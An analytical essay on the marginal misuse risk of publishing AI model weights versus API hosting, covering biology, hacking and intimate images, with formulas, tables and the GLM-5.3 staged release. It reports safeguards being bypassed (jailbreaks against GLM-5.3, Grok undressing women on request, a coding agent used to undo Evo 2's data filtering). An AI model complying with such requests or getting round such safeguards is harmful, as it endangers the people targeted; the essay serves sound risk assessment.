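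A bigger problem is whose *b* to use. An average over everyone who might try gives a novice the same weight as a trained virologist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trained groups account for 90% of the outbreak risk and 90% of them would get past the API, while novices account for the other 10% of the risk and only 2% of them would get past it. Weighted by risk, *b* is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.81, so hosting prevents little of the risk even though it stops nearly everyone who tries. If novices instead account for 90% of the risk, *b* is about 0.11 and hosting prevents most of it.

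Much of the disagreement about open weights and biology is over whether AI is more dangerous in the hands of amateurs or experts. People who worry mainly about amateurs have good reason to value a host's safeguards, while those who worry mainly about experts should expect less from classifiers and more from account investigations or vetted access.

### Hacking: why a low estimate in 2024 may not hold

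In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in one part of hacking, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it breaks. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models. They also doubted that hosts could identify misuse reliably, since looking for flaws is often legitimate. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

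In the formula's terms, *u* was small, and *o* − *b* may have been small too. AISI's tests are among the best public evidence that *u* has since grown. In early 2024, the models it tested completed about a tenth of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by late 2025 they completed about half. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of the simulated network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had done this, though the network had no active defenders.

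The open models that attackers could use instead have improved as well. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months, depending on the test. A new open model that is no better than GLM-5.3 or K3 therefore still adds little risk, because attackers already have useful models that are at least as good. In 2024, the added risk was small because even the best models did little for attackers.

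The judgement also rested on Kapoor and colleagues' stated assumption that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing have that access, but most hospitals and small software projects don't. The 2024 judgement also didn't cover all of hacking. Kapoor and colleagues say that writing malware, for example, needs its own analysis.

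The next table applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a frontier model. The results are additional successes per 1,000 attempts, and *u* − *s* is in percentage points.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis | Result at low | Result at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *o* | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Assumed | −2 | 8 |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Assumed | 12 | −4 |
| *u* − *s* | 0 | 2 | 19 | Low and middle: assumed. High: gap between two models on a simulated network | 0 | 38 |

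With the middle values, open release adds (0.7 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.4 percentage points, or four successes per 1,000 attempts. The low value for *u* − *s* fits ordinary hacking, if Uren is right that an open model on the attacker's own machine is already good enough. The high value is the gap between GPT-6 Sol Daybreak and DeepSeek on the harder of Vals's two networks, which was six objectives out of 31. The middle value assumes that only about a tenth of that gap would carry over to real targets, because a test score doesn't measure the chance of success against them.

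Here too, *u* − *s* has the widest range, but *b* can change the sign. If nine in ten attackers get past the API and only seven in ten can use the weights, the API release looks worse, though again only if the open release replaces the API.

Changing one input at a time hides how much the inputs affect each other. If the advantage is 19 points and only one attacker in ten gets past the API, open release adds 114 successes per 1,000 attempts, far more than either change produces alone. A developer should therefore first give the best open rival the same attack tasks, tools and budget as its own model. If the rival does equally well, further work on *b* will barely affect the answer, but if the new model is far ahead, the answer will depend mainly on the quality of the API's safeguards.

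### Intimate images: can a host prevent them?

Kapoor and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent, judging that open image models added considerable risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and before 2021 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the fine-tuned model, people with no special skill could use it. Many of the models ran on a laptop or a phone.

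Kapoor and colleagues contrasted this with closed models, whose developers "can enforce guardrails". But developers don't always enforce them. Around the turn of 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X could ask Grok, a model hosted by his company xAI, to alter photographs that other people had posted. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and it often complied.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total includes images of people in swimwear or underwear and doesn't show how many of them had consented, so it isn't a count of illegal images. Even if only one in ten was abusive, Grok made about three times as many abusive images in 11 days as the Telegram bot's known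 total.

xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users. In mid-January it said that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily cut off access to Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one later that month.

The episode is strong evidence that hosting a model does not by itself prevent misuse. At the episode's peak, *b* must have been close to one for many requests, and users needed no jailbreak. But regulators had one company to pressure, and once it decided to act, it could change the tool for all its users at once. No one could do the same for the image models that people had downloaded since 2022.

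The table applies the same formula to the decision to publish a new image model. An attempt succeeds if it produces a convincing image of the intended person. Results are per 1,000 attempts.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis | Result at low | Result at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *o* | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Assumed | 5 | 35 |
| *b* | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.95 | Assumed; the high value represents a host like Grok before the restrictions | 29 | −18 |
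| *u* − *s* | 0 | 5 | 60 | Assumed; the high value represents the first open models compared with Photoshop | 0 | 240 |

The middle values give 20 more successes per 1,000 attempts. The high value for *u* − *s* fits 2022, but the low one is probably more accurate now because people who want to make such images can already download good tools. The considerable risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 came from releasing open image models in the first place, and each new one may not add as much.

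The number of attempts matters more than anything in the table. Suppose that an open model attracts 100,000 attempts in a month because it takes some effort to install, and that 60% of them succeed, producing 60,000 images. A button in a popular app attracts five million attempts, and its safeguards stop 90% of them, which leaves 500,000 images. The hosted tool does about eight times the harm despite its much better safeguards. An assessor therefore has to multiply the average chance of success for each kind of release by its number of attempts before subtracting.

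The damage from each image can also depend on how the model is released. Tse and colleagues note that a host can add watermarks or other marks of origin to everything its model produces, but users of open weights can remove them. These marks can help platforms find the images and investigators trace them, although they don't undo the humiliation once others have seen a picture. Some defences work whichever model the attacker used. Kapoor and colleagues mention Stop NCII, a non-profit that coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. They also think action against shared models built specifically for this abuse is feasible and justified.

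Nobody can fill in the table with real data yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers the harm from AI-generated intimate images well documented but says systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

### Adding time to the formula

The tables describe a single moment, but a host can improve its safeguards after release while the published weights stay as they are. To include this, the assessor calculates the difference for each month and takes the average:

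*average difference = average over the months of (o − b)(u − s)*

Suppose the model's advantage is two percentage points, nine in ten attackers can use the weights, and the API starts out badly protected, with *b* at 0.8. On release day, open release adds only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points over the API. After two months, the host introduces a better classifier and *b* falls to 0.2. From then on the difference is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points, and the average over the year is 1.2 points, six times the figure for release day.

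A rival may also publish an equally good open model, which ends the difference. If that happens after seven months, the average falls to about 0.6. If the host also takes six months to introduce the classifier, its better safeguards make a difference for only one month, and the average is about 0.2.

Weak API safeguards on release day are therefore a poor argument for publishing weights if the host has a record of fixing problems quickly. But the promise of better safeguards is worth very little if the host usually takes about as long to fix problems as open models take to catch up. The assessor can check the host's speed by looking at its earlier patches. The calculation shouldn't assume that safeguards only get better, because *b* rises whenever someone publishes a new jailbreak.

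The three kinds of misuse also differ in how much an early success matters. A hacker who gets help in the first month can attack only the targets that are vulnerable then. A harmful image can circulate for years, and a biological attack in the first month could outweigh any later improvement. An assessor of biological risk should therefore look at the worst month as well as the average.

### Adding the benefit to defenders

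A second term can account for defenders who use the model:

*net effect = (o − b)(u − s) − (p − q)g*

Here *p* is the share of targets whose defenders would use the open model, *q* is the share whose defenders would use it through the API, and *g* is how many percentage points the model's use takes off an attacker's chance of success against those targets. Subtracting *q* excludes the defenders who could get the same help through the API.

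With the middle values for hacking, open release adds 0.4 points to attackers' chance of success. Suppose that three in ten targets would be defended with the open model and one in ten with the hosted one, a difference of 0.2. Open release then breaks even if defending a target with the model lowers an attacker's chance of success by two points, because 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the drop is three points, open release reduces the number of successful attacks. All these inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured *g*.

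*g*, like *u* − *s*, has to be the model's advantage over what people can already run. If attackers gain nothing over K3, defenders who could run K3 usually don't gain much either, unless the new model is cheaper to run or specifically better at defensive tasks.

For biology, *g* is probably close to zero over the months that matter, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. For intimate images, another image generator seems unlikely to protect the person in the photograph. Therefore, *g* matters mainly for hacking.

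### Where the formula fails

Many attackers use several models, but the formula assumes that they use either the new model or the best substitute. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda and other purposes. Zhang and colleagues gave their novices several models because real attackers could check one model's answers against another's.

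GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how someone without expertise in biology used Claude Code, a hosted programming tool, to retrain the open biology model Evo 2, effectively undoing the filtering of its training data. This person could have done little with Evo 2's weights without a coding tool, and the coding tool isn't a biology model, so testing the two separately would have missed what they could do together.

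Suppose an attacker gains three points from a hosted model and two from a new open one, but seven from using both. Under the formula, publishing the open model adds nothing because the hosted model is better, when it actually adds four points. The assessor can partly correct this by defining *s* as the uplift from everything available before the release and *u* as the uplift from the same tools plus the new model. But no one can test every combination, and a model published today may become dangerous because of a tool that comes out next year.

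People drawn in by easy access are also hard to account for. The assessor can include them in the number of attempts, as in the image button example, but has to guess how many there will be. A host can open a new feature to a few users, watch what they ask for and withdraw it if the requests look bad. A developer that publishes weights finds out only after release, and then mostly from other people's reports.

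The formula also leaves out harms that involve no attacker. Tse and colleagues describe how a flaw in a widely used open model can spread to the products other companies build on it, so that they all fail in similar ways. Each company then has to install the fix itself.

Like the framework of Kapoor and colleagues, the formula can't account for risks that nobody yet understands. It assigns zero risk to any misuse that isn't on the assessor's list. An API may be no better at preventing such misuse on the first day, since nobody writes a classifier for something they haven't thought of. But the host can respond once it learns of the problem, and that ability has value even when no one can quantify it. An assessor should report this advantage separately, in words, because adding an invented margin for unknown harms would make the result look more complete without making it more accurate.

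## From the comparison to a release decision

Suppose an assessor estimates that publishing a model's weights would raise attackers' chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, compared with selling the same model through an API. To decide whether to publish, the developer also needs to know what good the open weights would do, how wrong the estimate could be, and whether the decision could be reversed if the estimate turned out to be wrong.

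The benefits of open weights need the same baseline as the risk. If the alternative is an API, anything customers would also get from the API doesn't count as a benefit of openness. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as Chinese ones, but that compares different companies' models. Z.AI could sell GLM-5.3 at the same price without publishing its weights, so the only price benefit of openness is any reduction caused by competition between hosts.

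Other benefits do depend on open weights. Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb could hardly do that if Alibaba offered its Qwen models only on its own servers. Tse and colleagues add that some safety research requires direct access to a model's parameters, and that people can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect.

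Nobody has a common unit for comparing these benefits with a higher chance of a disease outbreak. Tse and colleagues accept that developers with different tolerances for risk will reach different decisions about the same model. A developer can still say how much added risk it thinks the benefits justify, which gives critics a specific judgement to dispute.

### Why a reversible choice is worth more

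A developer that starts with an API can publish the weights later, but one that publishes the weights can't take them back. The marginal risk formula leaves out this advantage of API release, which is largest when the developer is unsure about the risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing the weights has a 70% chance of being better for society than an API release, by 10 units a month, and a 30% chance of being worse, by 20 units a month. On average, publishing is better by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit a month, so a developer who considered only the average would publish immediately.

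Suppose the developer first sells API access for six months and uses the time for tests. If the tests show which case applies, the developer publishes the weights only if they would do good. Over three years, this is worth 0.7 × 10 × 30 = 210 units, compared with 36 from publishing immediately. The table also shows what happens when the tests are worse or the delay is shorter. In the last column, another developer publishes an equally good model after seven months, so the first developer's model no longer makes a difference.

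| When the developer publishes | Harmful cases the tests catch | Value over three years | Value if a rival catches up after seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | None | 36 | 7 |
| After two weeks | All | 248.5 | 45.5 |
| After two weeks | Half | 142 | 26 |
| After two weeks | None | 35.5 | 6.5 |
| After six months | All | 210 | 7 |
| After six months | Half | 120 | 4 |
| After six months | None | 30 | 1 |

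Waiting helps only if the developer learns something and would act on it; otherwise it just postpones the benefit. A six-month delay is also too long when a rival will catch up in seven months, because even perfect tests would then make waiting no better than publishing immediately. A two-week delay gives up so little benefit that, in the last column, it is worthwhile if the tests catch more than about 1.3% of the harmful cases.

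The advantage of waiting shrinks as the developer becomes more confident that the release won't cause harm. If the chance of harm were 5% instead of 30%, a two-week delay would have to catch about two-thirds of the harmful cases to be worthwhile. The example also assumes that more thorough tests take no longer, which is rarely true. OpenAI did its worst-case tests of gpt-oss before publishing the weights, when a bad result could still have changed its decision.

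A delay mainly hurts people an API doesn't serve, such as researchers who need the weights and defenders with confidential data. The developer may also lose users to rivals. According to Uren, open-weight models handled 60% of American demand, measured in tokens, on OpenRouter in August 2026, and most of those models were Chinese. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many models.

An API release isn't completely reversible either, because competitors may have distilled the model or someone may have stolen the weights. But the developer can still stop new misuse of its own service.

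### Releases between an API and open weights

A developer that sells API access before publishing the weights can see what people try to do with the model, provided it monitors use. It learns less about attackers who avoid monitored services. Results from the hosted version also don't carry over to the weights. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the type of release changes.

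Vetted access is easier to reverse than a public API because the developer has fewer users and knows who they are. It suits a model that mainly benefits security teams, but it does much less for a start-up that wants to build its own product on the weights.

A single leak turns a gated download into an open one. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights within a year, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 20 recipients and 92% with 500. A gated download can therefore protect a model shared with a few laboratories, but probably not one shared with every university that applies.

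Developers can watermark the weights, which may help investigators identify a leaked copy even after someone has modified it, but a determined user can defeat the watermark. Researchers are also working on encrypted weights that run only with an authorised key. In principle, this would let a developer end access to a downloaded model, but Tse and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated it at frontier scale.

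The developer can also publish a less capable model and keep the best one behind an API. Z.AI published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash while still holding back those of GLM-5.3. A smaller model isn't necessarily safer, because more people can run it. Suppose the full model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the best substitute, and half of attackers can run it. The small one raises it by 1.2 points, and nine in ten can run it. Publishing the full model then adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 point to attackers' average chance of success, and publishing the small one adds 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 points.

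Publishing a model trained on filtered data is another option, though a more realistic one for biology than for hacking.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can build working exploits, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

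According to Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 added little risk over existing open models for finding flaws, but more for exploiting them. It led an August version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by only 1.2 points on CyberGym, and led Kimi K3 by about 22 points on ExploitBench.

Accounts of the staged release don't quite match. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners tested the model first and the API followed. But according to SemiAnalysis, Z.AI's launch post said that the weights would be public "soon in two weeks" and offered immediate access through its API, its subscription for programmers and its coding tool. Subscriptions started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Both accounts could be accurate if the partners received the model before the launch, or received a version with fewer restrictions. Either way, ordinary customers could use GLM-5.3 while the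 weights were withheld.

Z.AI also announced a date before it had finished testing. A delay protects the public only if a bad result can stop the release, and stopping is harder when it means breaking a public promise. A developer should instead announce which results would make it keep the weights private, and leave the date open. The *GLM-5.3* card includes the hacking scores but no results from the safety evaluations, so outsiders can't tell what the company learned in those two weeks.

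Later tests suggest that the final safeguards were weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks (*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, The Straits Times). GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once.

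Stronger refusals wouldn't have lasted long once the weights were public. Z.AI acknowledged at launch that it couldn't control how people modified or used the published model. The best argument for the delay is that it gave defenders a short head start. Z.AI claimed that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and offered to scan open-source projects for more.

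Even a permanent hold might not have kept this ability from a well-funded group. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from further training. Z.AI had already published GLM-5.2's weights, so a group with enough computing power and skill could have trained them toward the same ability. GLM-5.3 spread quickly once Z.AI published it. Its Hugging Face page has recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions.

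### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI sorts models into three zones before release:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if others remove the safeguards or retrain the model for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
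| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, restrict access, or offer an API while evaluating the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

To place a model in a zone, the developer considers where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do after retraining, and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. This lets developers account for context, but two developers could put the same model in different zones without either clearly breaking the rules.

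The yellow zone is particularly hard to apply to open weights, because most of its protections stop working once the weights are published. A staged release that ends with an open download limits access only until the last stage. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release but don't assign it to a zone. It would make sense to require a model to reach the green zone before its weights are released, either because tests show that altered copies pose an acceptable risk or because defenders have had time to prepare. If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on hosting platforms and defenders to limit the damage.

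The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only lighter checks. This could be too lenient, because many attackers can't get unrestricted help from the best closed models. For those attackers, the relevant comparison is with other open-weight models. According to The Straits Times, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading American systems in hacking, but also called it the most capable open-weight model for such work.

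### Should open weights face stricter limits?

Tse and colleagues advise developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They reason that a host's safeguards reduce some of the risk from a closed model, but note that this assumes effective internal governance.

The earlier formula shows how much depends on that assumption. It multiplies the share of attackers who can use the model by its advantage over the substitute, so a developer that sets a limit on added risk can work out how large an advantage to allow:

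*largest acceptable advantage = limit on added risk ÷ share of attackers who can use the model*

Suppose the limit is 0.9 percentage points. If nine in ten attackers can use the open weights, the model's advantage can be at most one point. If only one in ten can get past the API, the hosted version's advantage can be up to nine points, so a much more dangerous model would be acceptable. But if eight in ten can get past the API, the hosted version's advantage can be at most about 1.1 points, almost the same as for open weights.

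Weak API safeguards remove most of the reason to treat API-only release differently from open weights, so the limit for the API should be tightened. A company whose API barely slows attackers down should assess its hosted models almost as if it had published their weights. So should a company that uses a competitor clause to relax its safeguards.

Open weights carry some added risk even when the API's safeguards are weak on release day, because the host can improve those safeguards later and other people may make the published weights more dangerous. If later retraining could add half a point to the model's advantage, a developer with a one-point limit should publish the weights only if the advantage is half a point or less today.

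Tse and colleagues suggest that limits for open models might rise over time, as outside researchers find and help fix the models' weaknesses. Raising the limits would require evidence that people install the fixes, and attackers have no reason to install them.

### How governments treat open weights

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* says marginal risks and benefits would be extremely hard to quantify even if someone could predict models' capabilities exactly. The agency wanted the government to track "leading indicators" of danger, including what the best closed models could do, because open models would probably catch up within months or years.

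The recommendation was reasonable when even the best models did little for attackers. But Mythos Preview was this kind of warning in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 followed four months later with a strong ability to build exploits on its own. Monitoring helps only if the government has decided what to do when an indicator changes. In July 2026 the US still had no detailed federal safety standards, even for American models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

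The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", and publishing the weights doesn't exempt them. Tse and colleagues summarise what these open-weight developers are expected to do under the Act's Code of Practice: evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. An open-weight developer can run the tests as well as anyone else, but it will usually learn about incidents only from other people.

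Someone who changes an open model enough to significantly alter its capabilities or systemic risk becomes a provider under these rules. The rule could cover METR's hypothetical biotechnology start-up, which retrains an open model for its own research and publishes the result, but it is unlikely to affect an anonymous user who removes a model's refusals and uploads the copy.

As of mid-November 2026, the United States had not restricted Chinese AI companies. Officials were considering whether to make American firms disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times. Disclosure might embarrass companies such as Airbnb, but it wouldn't affect criminals' use of the models. On 16 November, the Commerce Department limited China's remote access to advanced American chips (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI*,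 2026). That rule could slow the training of future models but can't affect weights people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Federal testing covers Chinese open models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI has since tested K3 and GLM-5.3.

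CAISI can test published weights without the developer's permission, but by then its findings can't stop the release. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due. The tests also cover only part of the question about marginal risk. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines instead of using the company's API. This is a good way to study the open version, but it doesn't show how many attackers DeepSeek's own service would have stopped.

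### Three policy positions and their baselines

According to Willison, 235 companies, including OpenAI, had signed Microsoft's July 2026 open letter by early August. He reads it as an attempt to prevent a government ban or limits on open models. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Their baseline is a world that relies solely on closed models. That is the right baseline for judging a proposal to ban open weights in general, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to publish one unusually capable model this month.

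Anthropic opposes a ban as well. Dario Amodei argues that stopping American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic instead wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei says the tests would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

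Amodei uses restricted release as his baseline when he says that open weights may carry more risk than closed models. His testing proposal has no baseline, so a regulator would still have to decide whether a model fails because of its total danger or because of the danger it adds beyond existing models. The regulator would also need to test open models with retrained weights and closed models with jailbreak attempts on the whole service.

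Axios reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say greater scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules that keep out competitors. Anthropic does stand to gain if its open rivals face delays. Exempting less capable models would reduce this problem, but would not help a small company that trains a very capable one.

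The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the claim that open models pose a greater risk than equally powerful closed ones, and considers neither kind inherently better. It also uses restricted release as its baseline, at least implicitly, but doesn't measure how well closed models' safeguards work. Its article wrongly attributes the attack on Hugging Face to Claude, when OpenAI's agents carried it out. Cato is mainly concerned with how government restrictions would affect innovation and liberty, so its baseline for policy is a market without those restrictions.

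None of the three wants a general ban on open weights. They differ more over who has to produce evidence, and when. Anthropic's proposal would require the developer of a highly capable model to test it before releasing the weights. Cato and the letter's signatories put more of the burden on governments to justify a restriction. Because released weights can't be recalled, evidence is much more useful before release, but a regulator that demands too much of it could delay a harmless model for most of the few months it would have been new.
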